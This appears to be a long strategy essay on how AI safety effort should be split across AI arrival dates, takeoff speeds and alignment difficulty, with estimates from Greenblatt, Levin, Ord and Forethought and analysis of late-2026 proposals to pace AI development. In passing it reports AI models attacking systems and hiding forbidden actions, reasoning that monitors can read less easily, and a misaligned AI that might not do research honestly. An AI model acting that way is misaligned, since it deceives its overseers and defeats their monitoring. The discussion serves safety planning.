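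Extra work on the worst combination can be hard to justify. Suppose that combination has a 20% chance, and fast takeoff with easier alignment has a 15% chance and gains 2.2 points from one more unit of work. A unit spent on the worst combination is then the better choice only if it adds more than 1.6 points there. If the work required there is log-uniformly distributed between 100 and 10,000 units, no single unit can add more than about 0.22 points, even after the first 100 are done. To reach 1.6, a supporter would have to think that the requirement probably falls in a narrow range just above the existing work, or that the project could achieve as much as many ordinary units.

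## Whether to prepare for early arrival first

Preparing for early arrival is easier to justify than preparing for the worst combination. AI that automates AI research by 2028 might still be fairly easy to align, in which case extra work could be enough to align it. And if it hasn't arrived by then, the people who prepared for it can move to other work.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for this priority in 2026, in reply to an essay by Toby Ord, a co-author of the 2014 advice on takeoff speeds. Ord recommended planning for a wide range of arrival dates. Greenblatt agreed that the range is wide but thought most people in AI safety, or at least most of the skilled labour, should focus on short timelines.

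### Greenblatt's reasons

Greenblatt considers early arrival quite likely. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) reported that AI could often complete very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. He also nearly doubled his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. He warned that his guesses were unstable.

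He also thinks work has more leverage if AI arrives early. Few people are preparing for that case, and they can target their work better because less will have changed by the time it matters. The risk is also higher, and he expects people to think better about concrete, near-term problems than remote ones.

The higher risk from early arrival probably adds little leverage. Greenblatt's 2022 estimates put the risk only about 1.3 times as high if AGI arrived in the late 2020s as in the 2030s. If a unit of work removed the same fraction of the risk in both cases, it would do 1.3 times as much good in the earlier one. It could do less because, as the S-curve objection holds, the work might fall far short of what alignment needs. Greenblatt says this part of his argument depends on his views about risk. A large advantage for preparing for early arrival would have to come mostly from neglect and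 better targeting.

Higher risk can even be a reason to prioritise late arrival. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that if the overall risk is low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on that case. But if catastrophe is very likely, humanity may survive only if AI takes a long time to arrive, and work whose benefits come later may do more good. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic scenarios, since a lot of the risk lies in the pessimistic ones. However, this doesn't show how much people can reduce the risk in those scenarios.

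His other main argument is that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI arrives late, and is more useful in that case than long-term work would be if AI arrived early. A tool for monitoring today's language models would probably still help with the language models of 2033, whereas a ten-year plan to train researchers would achieve little by 2028. But this depends on why AI is late. If Byrnes is right that language models are a dead end, late arrival would probably mean a different kind of AI, and much of the work on language models would not carry over.

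Greenblatt also expects work on short timelines to do little harm if AI comes late. A commenter was sceptical, because Anthropic and other companies seem to use the possibility of early arrival to justify advancing AI themselves. Someone else replied that these companies exist to build advanced AI and would do so anyway. The commenter answered that people still choose whether to work for the companies or fund them, and that the justification may affect those choices. Spreading the argument for short timelines could do a lot of harm in this way, even if every safety project that results is harmless.

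### Levin's calculation

Trevor Levin turned Greenblatt's reasoning into numbers in *Timelines to what?* (2026), the essay that recommends treating timelines as a distribution. It appeared in *Multiplier*, a newsletter from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Levin starts with "decision importance", meaning how much of AI's effect on the future people will decide in each period. Greenblatt had endorsed a rough set of figures in conversation. Levin multiplies each by the leverage of work aimed at that period and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

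| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Importance × leverage | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2029** | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| **2029–2032** | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| **2033–2036** | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| **After 2036** | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Decision importance is weighted towards later dates than Greenblatt's forecast for full automation, because some of the biggest decisions, such as how to use AI to improve civilisation, would come after full automation.

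The multipliers have a weak basis. Levin crudely reused the median answers to a slightly different question from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and says they are quite possibly totally wrong. He thinks the arguments for stronger multipliers are about as good as the arguments for weaker ones. Here are the shares with weaker ones, leaving the two middle periods at 1:

| Multipliers before 2029 and after 2036 | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
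|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 and 1/3 (Levin)** | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| **2 and 1/2** | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| **1.5 and 2/3** | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| **1 and 1** | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |

If the last multiplier is always the inverse of the first, the years before 2029 get the largest share when the first multiplier is above about 1.7, and more than half only when it is above 3.7. So even Levin's numbers don't support putting most of the effort into the next two years, though they do support putting most of it into the years up to 2032. Those years get 68% with his multipliers and still get 58% with the ones in the second row.

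These figures cover all important decisions about AI. For someone who only wants to prevent an AI takeover, the date of full automation may matter more than later decisions about how to use AI. If we take Greenblatt's "a little under 30%" as 28%, a multiplier of 3 for arrival before 2029 and 1 for every later date gives arrival before 2029 about 54% of the weight. People who agree about timelines and leverage can therefore still disagree about priorities because they have different goals.

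Levin's example is a choice between starting a policy job at once and spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make the person 40% more effective each year until 2036. On the figures above, the degree adds 40% of the 45 points of importance in 2029–2036, or 18 points. In exchange, the person loses the 15 points before 2029, times the multiplier on those points. The degree is therefore the better choice only if that multiplier is below 1.2, and Levin concludes that the degree isn't worth doing.

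But Levin assumes that the degree has no effect after 2036, when 40% of the important decisions are still to come. If the degree kept its full effect, the multiplier would have to exceed about 1.8 before the job became the better choice. He doesn't rule out long-term investments, and he isn't sure that the safety field's current split is far from the one he calculates.

### What it is worth to avoid a takeover

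Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note, estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, depending on when AI arrives. They measure this by the chance that a world without a takeover reaches one of the best possible futures. In their rough model, four other things have to go right:

| Chance that | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
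| **Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything** | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| **No other catastrophe ruins the future** | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| **Enough people with good values have influence** | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| **They avoid locking in mistakes and can bargain with people who have other values** | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| **All four** | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

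The years are when AI research becomes fully automated, and each chance is conditional on everything above it having gone right. MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks only a narrow range of values may be good enough. But only the ratio between the totals for the two dates matters here. Avoiding a takeover is worth about 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's.

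If someone could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the case where AI arrives in 2035, work on the 2027 case would therefore have more leverage only if they could reduce the risk in that case by more than 1.29 or 1.54 points. These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. If arrival in 2027 were half as likely as in 2035, they would double to about 2.6 and 3.1.

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet the 29% to 54% condition, and should focus on shorter timelines. They advise funders to concentrate on arrival closer to 2035, because more time makes it easier to spend large sums well. A slower takeoff might also leave a long period in which funders can pay for AIs to do safety research, running as many copies as they can afford without having to find or train each one. They tentatively suggest that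 people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, focus on timelines as long as 2045, because a takeover is less likely to make that work pointless if AI arrives late.

Greenblatt finds a similar point the most convincing objection to his own view. If much of the work should aim to improve the future rather than prevent takeover, and work on improving the future has more leverage on longer timelines, then fewer people should focus on early arrival. He doesn't currently accept either premise, but he is very uncertain. His advice and Forethought's largely agree for researchers who can start now.

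The percentages deserve little confidence. Taylor and MacAskill say that with a slightly different model, or on another day, they could easily have found that the future is most valuable if AI arrives *early*. Taylor's figures for 2045 also contain an error. Her four probabilities multiply to about 16%, not the 14% in the note. By her inputs, avoiding a takeover is therefore worth about 75% more in 2035 than in 2045, not 93% more.

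Adjusting for the value of the future would lower the share for the years before 2029 from 44% to about 40% on Taylor's figures and 35% on MacAskill's, but it would remain the largest of the four shares. This assumes that Levin's multipliers describe only how much risk people can remove, and that the years 2029–2036 resemble Forethought's 2035 scenario. Greenblatt's importance figures may already reflect how good he expects the future to be at each date, in which case the adjustment would count that twice.

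### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree so much that it would be overconfident to assume one group is right, and many of those experts are very uncertain themselves. He pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, who at the time thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

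Kokotajlo's group has since become much more confident of early arrival, but the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still gives a median of 2050, so the disagreement has not narrowed. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that has doubled the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% range runs from about three years away to a hundred.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. Uncertainty about the date doesn't justify picking a convenient one or waiting for better evidence, just as a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly towards early arrival, and might even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

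Another commenter on his essay accepted broad timelines but doubted that the field is well hedged against early arrival. In their view, too many people work on solving alignment and too few on delaying advanced AI. They also thought that many researchers study problems other than alignment on the assumption that there will be plenty of time, and that almost none explain how those problems could be solved if time were short. The commenter and Ord could both be right, since much of the field may be preparing for early arrival with methods that wouldn't work in time. Nobody seems to have measured how the field's work is split. Delaney suggests doing so, which would help more than further argument about whether the field leans too far one way.

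#### When a long project is still worth starting

Ord's example of a long project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. So the book loses only a fifth of its expected value, and it may still be the best thing its author could do.

That counts the chance that the book comes too late, but not that work may have more leverage if AI arrives early, which Ord treats as a separate consideration. To include both, compare a five-year project with one that produces results immediately. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before the long project is finished. Let *L* be the good that the short project does if AI arrives early, and *t* the good it does if AI arrives late. The long project is worth more if the good it does in the late case exceeds

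*t + L × p ÷ (1 − p)*

A value of 1 for *t* means that the short project keeps all its usual value, and 0 means that its results are useless by then. With Ord's 20% chance and Greenblatt's 50%, the long project has to do this much good:

| | 20% chance of early arrival | 50% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| **Early work has no extra leverage (*L* = 1, *t* = 1)** | 1.25 | 2 |
| **Early work has three times the leverage and stays useful (*L* = 3, *t* = 1)** | 1.75 | 4 |
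| **Early work has three times the leverage but goes out of date (*L* = 3, *t* = 0)** | 0.75 | 3 |

Greenblatt's probability is for full automation of AI research, which may come before the AI Ord has in mind, so their disagreement is somewhat smaller than it looks in the two columns.

A long project that does ten times as much good is worth starting in every case in the table. Ord says some projects do 10 or even 100 times as much good as the alternative. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to charity. But few people have an option like that, and the founders we hear from are the ones who succeeded. If the long project would do only two or three times as much good, the choice depends mostly on *p* and on whether the short project's results would stay useful.

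Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He wants people to specialise in different arrival dates, so that the community prepares for every plausible one without each person having to. Delaney agrees that an employee of a leading AI company should focus on much earlier dates than a high school student, even if both have the same forecast.

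Delaney suggests that people in the field should, on average, act as if AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of their own forecast, the date by which they think it has a 30% chance of having arrived. That date is around the start of 2029 on Greenblatt's probabilities and around 2033 on Ord's, so the same rule can lead to quite different plans. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that people should in theory weigh their impact across all possible dates.

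### Moving effort later

Another argument for starting with early arrival is that the plan is easier to change later. Delaney notes that it is easier to switch from planning for short timelines to planning for long ones than the other way round, because if AI turns out to be far off, there is still time to make a new plan.

Starting long-term work later sets it back, but often only moderately. If a research community would grow by 10% to 25% a year, starting it two years late makes it 17% to 36% smaller at any given date afterwards. Someone who instead plans for late arrival, and is two years into a five-year project when AI arrives, may have nothing useful to show for it. Waiting does more harm to work that has to happen in a fixed order, such as some international agreements, because extra people can't make up for the lost years.

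People may also keep postponing ten-year projects. If the next two years always look the most important, the same argument will apply in 2028 and again in 2030, and nobody will ever start those projects. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another, which he now considers a mistake.

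#### Which signs would appear in time

To switch at the right moment, people need to know which situation they are in. They can rule out early arrival just by waiting, since if AI research still needs people at the end of 2029, arrival before then is no longer possible. It is harder to learn in advance that arrival will be early. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only crude responses will still be possible. The AI Futures Project's forecasters took only three months to move their expected date for a Superhuman AI Researcher earlier, to 2027. A funder who waited for a change like that before preparing for early arrival would have about a year left. Preparations for early arrival therefore have to start before the evidence is clear, while many preparations for late arrival can wait.

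Evidence about takeoff speed is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide up their computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If full automation came after a few more months like those, an annual funding cycle would be too slow to respond. The figures are weaker evidence of how fast AI would improve *after* full automation, since a shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

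Alignment difficulty may be the last of the three to become clear. Some researchers hope that finding out whether alignment is hard will be easier than solving it. They want pessimists to turn their intuitions into predictions about today's weaker systems and then check whether the predicted failures occur. A clear case of a predicted failure could justify moving money quickly. Finding no failures would be weaker evidence, since the worst problems may not appear in weak systems. Researchers could also solve the easier problems and see how quickly the work goes, but progress on those may reveal little about the hard ones.

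Late arrival could be a sign that alignment is hard, because it would make Byrnes's new kind of AI more likely. People who plan to move their effort later should therefore not assume they will have more time to solve the same problem. They might need different research, some of which could take many years.

This makes a small amount of long-term work worth funding even for someone who mostly accepts Greenblatt's argument. The best candidates are projects that would suffer most from a later start, such as training researchers who could study a new kind of AI. A funder could also decide in advance what would make it change course, such as AI still leading less than half of AI research at the end of 2028. That would make it harder to keep postponing the change.

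#### A case from interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how neural networks work, by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has put more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study models' thinking at other levels of detail.

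Most of the reasons concern present needs. AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Developers also rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fully explaining how a model works has also proved difficult, but tools that translate its internal activity into text have improved and now support some of Anthropic's monitoring. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

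The case supports Greenblatt's claim about targeting, because the team can test its tools on real incidents instead of guessing what future systems will be like. It is also an example of a sign that came in time, because the team could respond when written reasoning had become harder to rely on but was still useful. But the shift would make sense even with fairly long timelines, so it isn't strong evidence that the team is betting on early arrival. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, anything that takes the full 18 months will come too late to help with that step.

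It is also some evidence against the claim that long-term work transfers poorly. Anthropic could move quickly because it already had a team, built around a long-term agenda, with years of practice at looking inside models. If it had funded only work with a payoff within 18 months from the start, it might have had far fewer people to redirect.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well. Each team may have chosen well for itself, but two major AI companies have now moved away from the same long-term goal. If AI arrives late, that goal may matter again, and the field will have missed years of work that is hard to speed up. Because the goal is now more neglected, the next funder could do more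 good by supporting it outside these companies, unless the difficulties that discouraged both teams mean it can't be reached.

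## Preparations that hold in the worst combination, and slowing takeoff instead

A funder who supports several kinds of safety work may be less hedged than it seems, because some of them fail together. Suppose a ten-year research programme is useless if timelines are short, and a plan to hand the remaining research to AI is useless if takeoff is fast. If short timelines and fast takeoff each have a 50% chance and are independent, both hedges fail 25% of the time. If they have a correlation of +0.4, that rises to 35%. A second ten-year programme wouldn't lower that figure, because it would fail whenever the first one did.

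Which hedges work well together therefore depends on which correlation is real. If Byrnes is right that the most dangerous kind of AI will arrive late and improve suddenly, the research programme would already be complete when the plan to use AI failed. If short timelines usually bring a fast takeoff, the programme and the plan will more often fail together.

Hedges can also fail together because they need the same people. The few researchers who can judge an AI's alignment work may also be the ones a company relies on to investigate suspicious behaviour. In a fast takeoff, the company would need them for both jobs in the same weeks.

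One way to find these weaknesses is to ask what each hedge would achieve if alignment were hard, timelines short and takeoff fast.

### Plans that are ready to use

Plans that use only today's techniques would at least be ready in time, and once running, they don't depend on a slow takeoff. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI research will probably become fully automated in 2027, companies have about a year to put such plans in place.

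If alignment takes far more research than people have done so far, no plan based on today's techniques will make a superintelligence safe. But some precautions are useful even if nobody knows how to align the next system. A company can protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, monitor what its AI researchers do, and decide in advance what evidence would make it stop.

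In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In a fast takeoff, its leaders might have only weeks to reach that conclusion, under heavy pressure not to. The promise would be more reliable if they agreed beforehand on what would convince them.

In the worst combination, plans made in advance can catch some failures and give people some more time, but they still have to use it to solve the harder problem.

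### Long research programmes

A ten-year research programme that starts now will be far from finished in 2027, but the forum post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that it could still be useful because AI systems might finish it. People can direct those systems towards an approach only if somebody has already described it clearly enough. Otherwise they have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to pursue. Partial progress therefore gives people more approaches to choose from, even if humans alone would have needed decades to make them practical. The argument applies mainly to theoretical work, such as decision theory, because research on monitoring and understanding today's models can be useful sooner.

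Commenters raised several objections:

- **Someone has to choose the approach.** If a company's leaders don't respect a line of research, they are unlikely to spend AI labour on it. The commenter who made this point concluded that researchers should put much more effort into making their work credible to those leaders.
- **Unfinished work may be a poor guide.** If the basic idea is wrong, it could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. One commenter guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, and pointed out that every hour spent on it is an hour not spent on present systems or policy.
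- **The AI may be untrustworthy.** An AI that is itself misaligned might not develop the research honestly, however well people have described it.

In reply to the first objection, another commenter said that outside researchers could direct the AI themselves, since companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best. But companies might stop selling this access, or keep most of their computing power for their own research. A third commenter added that if progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind the best could be as much less capable as GPT-2 was than GPT-4. So outsiders are least likely to have adequate AI when takeoff is fast.

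The post makes a reasonable case that long-term research keeps some of its value on short timelines. In the worst combination, though, nearly all of that value depends on AI finishing the work. The research is then not a separate hedge, because it fails whenever the plan to hand work to AI fails.

Researchers who accept the argument should also reorder their work. One commenter said the most important things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and evidence of whether it could eventually succeed. Another suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering much easier. A theorist might therefore spend 2027 working out how to recognise a correct solution instead of trying to complete one.

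### Handing alignment research to AI

The worst combination damages this plan in two ways. Fast takeoff leaves less time to use AIs as researchers before much more capable systems exist. Hard alignment gives these AIs more work to do and makes them less likely to be trustworthy. In its 2027 scenario, Forethought expects little time to use controlled human-level AI before superintelligence arrives.

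In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project also doesn't believe that people are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. The group holds this view even after allowing for the help companies hope to get from AI, though Lifland calls their plans for it "nebulous".

A company can improve its chances by deciding before takeoff how much labour safety will get. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If a company raised safety's share of its research labour from 5% to 10%, each step in capabilities would come with slightly more than twice as much safety labour, however fast the takeoff. But extra labour doesn't make an untrustworthy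 AI researcher trustworthy, so people would still need time to check its work.

### Money invested in AI companies

Investing in leading AI companies seems only a partial hedge against short timelines. The investments should grow most when AI advances quickly. On longer timelines, Forethought thinks the companies are more likely to lose their value in a slump or fall behind new competitors. But if full automation comes in 2027, it expects the safety community to be fairly rich from these investments and still unable to spend most of the money effectively in time.

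Having money and being able to use it are different things. The amount a funder can use is

*useful spending = the smaller of (funds available, amount that good projects can absorb in time)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder holds $100 million in AI shares, which rise to $400 million during a fast takeoff. The funder can find good uses for only $50 million in the few months that remain. If they had sold the shares a year earlier, they could have put $80 million into useful projects and achieved more, despite missing the gains. In a slow takeoff, they might have been able to spend all $400 million, for instance on AI labour.

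So this hedge does well financially in the worst combination, but the money is hard to turn into safety work. Funders could make this easier by approving grants in advance or reserving computing power for safety researchers. They would also need shares they could sell quickly.

Someone who expects short timelines and a fast takeoff should therefore spend much of their money before it starts, even if their shares would have been worth far more later.

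### Insuring against fast takeoff or making it less likely

All four hedges try to make a fast takeoff less harmful, whereas a slowdown makes one less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended that strategists consider slowing takeoff as well as preparing for a fast one, and the earlier two-by-two example shows how much a slowdown can matter.

In that example, hard alignment and fast takeoff each have a 50% chance. When alignment is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 90% if takeoff is fast and 40% if it is slow. When alignment is easier, the risks are 20% and 5%. We can compare preparations that lower the risk in the hard-and-fast case from 90% to 85% with a policy that lowers the chance of fast takeoff from 50% to 40%. The policy turns a fifth of fast takeoffs into slow ones, whether alignment is hard or not.

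| Reduction in total risk | No correlation | Correlation of +0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparing for hard and fast** | 1.25 points | 1.75 points |
| **Slowing takeoff, when alignment is hard** | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| **Slowing takeoff, when alignment is easier** | 0.75 points | 0.45 points |
| **Slowing takeoff, in total** | 3.25 points | 3.95 points |

Without a correlation, the policy moves 5 percentage points of probability from hard and fast to hard and slow, and each point moved lowers risk by half a percentage point. With the correlation, the hard-and-fast case starts at 35% probability instead of 25%, so the policy moves 7 points. The total reduction in risk rises by about a fifth.

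The correlation makes preparing more valuable too, and by a larger proportion. So it is a reason to do more about the hard-and-fast case, but it doesn't by itself favour slowing takeoff over preparing. Slowing takeoff is better here because preparations are assumed to remove only 5 points of risk in a case where little works, while a slow takeoff removes 50.

The table also doesn't show how hard each achievement would be. To match the preparations, the policy would have to lower the chance of a fast takeoff by about 3.8 percentage points with no correlation, or 4.4 with the correlation. Someone who controls a small research budget may have no way to do that, but a government or the head of a leading AI company might be able to.

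Slowing takeoff on purpose also differs from learning that takeoff will be slow. If Lifland's suggested correlation is right, a naturally slow takeoff is a bad sign for alignment because it suggests that research is unproductive, but a takeoff slowed by a law or an agreement doesn't suggest this. For the same reason, people who think that hard alignment and fast takeoff share a cause shouldn't expect a deliberate slowdown to make alignment easier, only to allow more time to work on it.

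### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. Two months earlier, in *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing this.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and he said no incident prompted the decision. He considers six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

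The effect on dangerous capabilities is much smaller in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland reports that the delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay, so when training starts the company can presumably use what it has learnt in the meantime. A six-week delay could therefore be a large sacrifice for Anthropic and still do little to slow takeoff.

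Amodei's other proposal is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next ones. A government agency could lengthen it. This targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
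|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60–90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff. For the longer version, they also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The second delay is longer than the first, so the waiting period lengthens takeoff as well as postponing its start. Subtracting one median from the other gives a rough estimate of about two extra weeks of takeoff for the short version and one and a half to three months for the long one.

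Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's 14 days are hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself. Even stopping all research for 14 days after each would add only 84 days.

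We can roughly estimate the value of such delays in the two-by-two example by assuming that a fast takeoff lasts one year, a slow one lasts three, and every extra month reduces the risk equally. When alignment is hard, each extra month then reduces the risk by about two points. Two to three extra days reduce it by at most 0.2 points, while one and a half to three extra months reduce it by about 3 to 6. Real months are unlikely to be equally useful, but the difference between the two measures is large enough that it would remain even if these estimates were far off.

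#### Limits that depend on safety

OpenAI proposed a different approach on the same day as Amodei's announcement. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports Altman adding that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew.

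Unlike a fixed delay, limits of this kind last longer when alignment is harder, because developers take longer to meet the conditions for going further. The policy therefore slows takeoff most in the cases where a slow takeoff helps most. But this works only if people can tell whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks disputes over that are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment, and his group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

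OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

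*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how much loss can fail to measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same. But GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's last point matters for alignment difficulty as well as speed. If Byrnes is right that reinforcement learning on hard tasks favours ruthlessness, a limit that slows one part of development but leads companies to rely more on such training could make their models harder to align.

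Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that the measure is incomplete. They think further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into fully automated AI researchers. As an extreme example of gaming, they describe a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They still support the proposal because companies could add other limits once a first standard existed.

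#### A limit set by law

Legislation could bind companies that wouldn't slow down voluntarily. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the US government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect full automation. Such a law would therefore come too late in the same short-timeline scenarios as a long research programme, unless companies or the government had already slowed development by other means.

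### Whether a delay would cause a jump later

A common objection to delay is that it builds up a compute overhang, so progress jumps when the delay ends. Larsen and colleagues point out that ideas can build up in the same way. Under a limit on pretraining loss, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could leak or steal the algorithms, and a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Almost every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem. A company that moves computing power from capabilities to safety can move it back, and one that has been waiting to use a new model can start using it.

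Suppose a limit delays full automation by six months, but the unused ideas then shorten takeoff by three months. People gain six months before takeoff but lose three months during it, when they could have studied much more capable systems. If a month of takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand, the limit does harm. A policy that slows AI down could therefore make the worst combination more likely.

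Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. An overhang may never cause a jump if the limits last, or if governments and companies lift them gradually. Larsen and colleagues would favour OpenAI's proposal much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. The objection is therefore strongest against a short, sudden pause with no plan for ending it.

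### Whether rivals would continue

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Stretching a one-year takeoff to three years would add two years, at least twice that lead. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Lifland agrees that the US lead is far too short, but thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it should resume development only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race to superintelligence, and then as slowly as it can without losing the race.

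Their disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and in September he wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimistic view without really arguing for it. A slowdown no longer than the US lead over China might be enough if alignment is only moderately hard, but the slowdown has to include China if alignment is as hard as Lifland fears.

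A domestic slowdown might also slow rivals a little. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, and weaker algorithms and models to steal. The US lead would therefore shrink more slowly during a pause, though Chinese companies could still do their own research.

### Whether a slowdown would cover a new kind of AI

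The current proposals mostly target large language models. If the hardest AI to align is Byrnes's brain-like kind, a limit on pretraining loss wouldn't apply to it, because such a system might not learn by predicting text. Larsen and colleagues raise a milder version of this problem. If a company trained a language model for a goal other than predicting the next piece of text, it might be unclear whether the company was evading the limit.

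Slowing progress on language models could even encourage the search for alternatives. Lorica notes that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to look for better ways to train models. If one of them found a new approach that was much harder to align, the limit would have delayed language models and hastened a more dangerous kind of AI.

Caps on computing power would cover more kinds of AI, since most new methods need experiments that use computing power. But they would do little to stop a system that someone could train on a single gaming graphics card, which Byrnes thinks is possible. Anyone who gives his scenario substantial weight therefore still needs long-term research on the new kind of AI, even if governments slow down the current kind.
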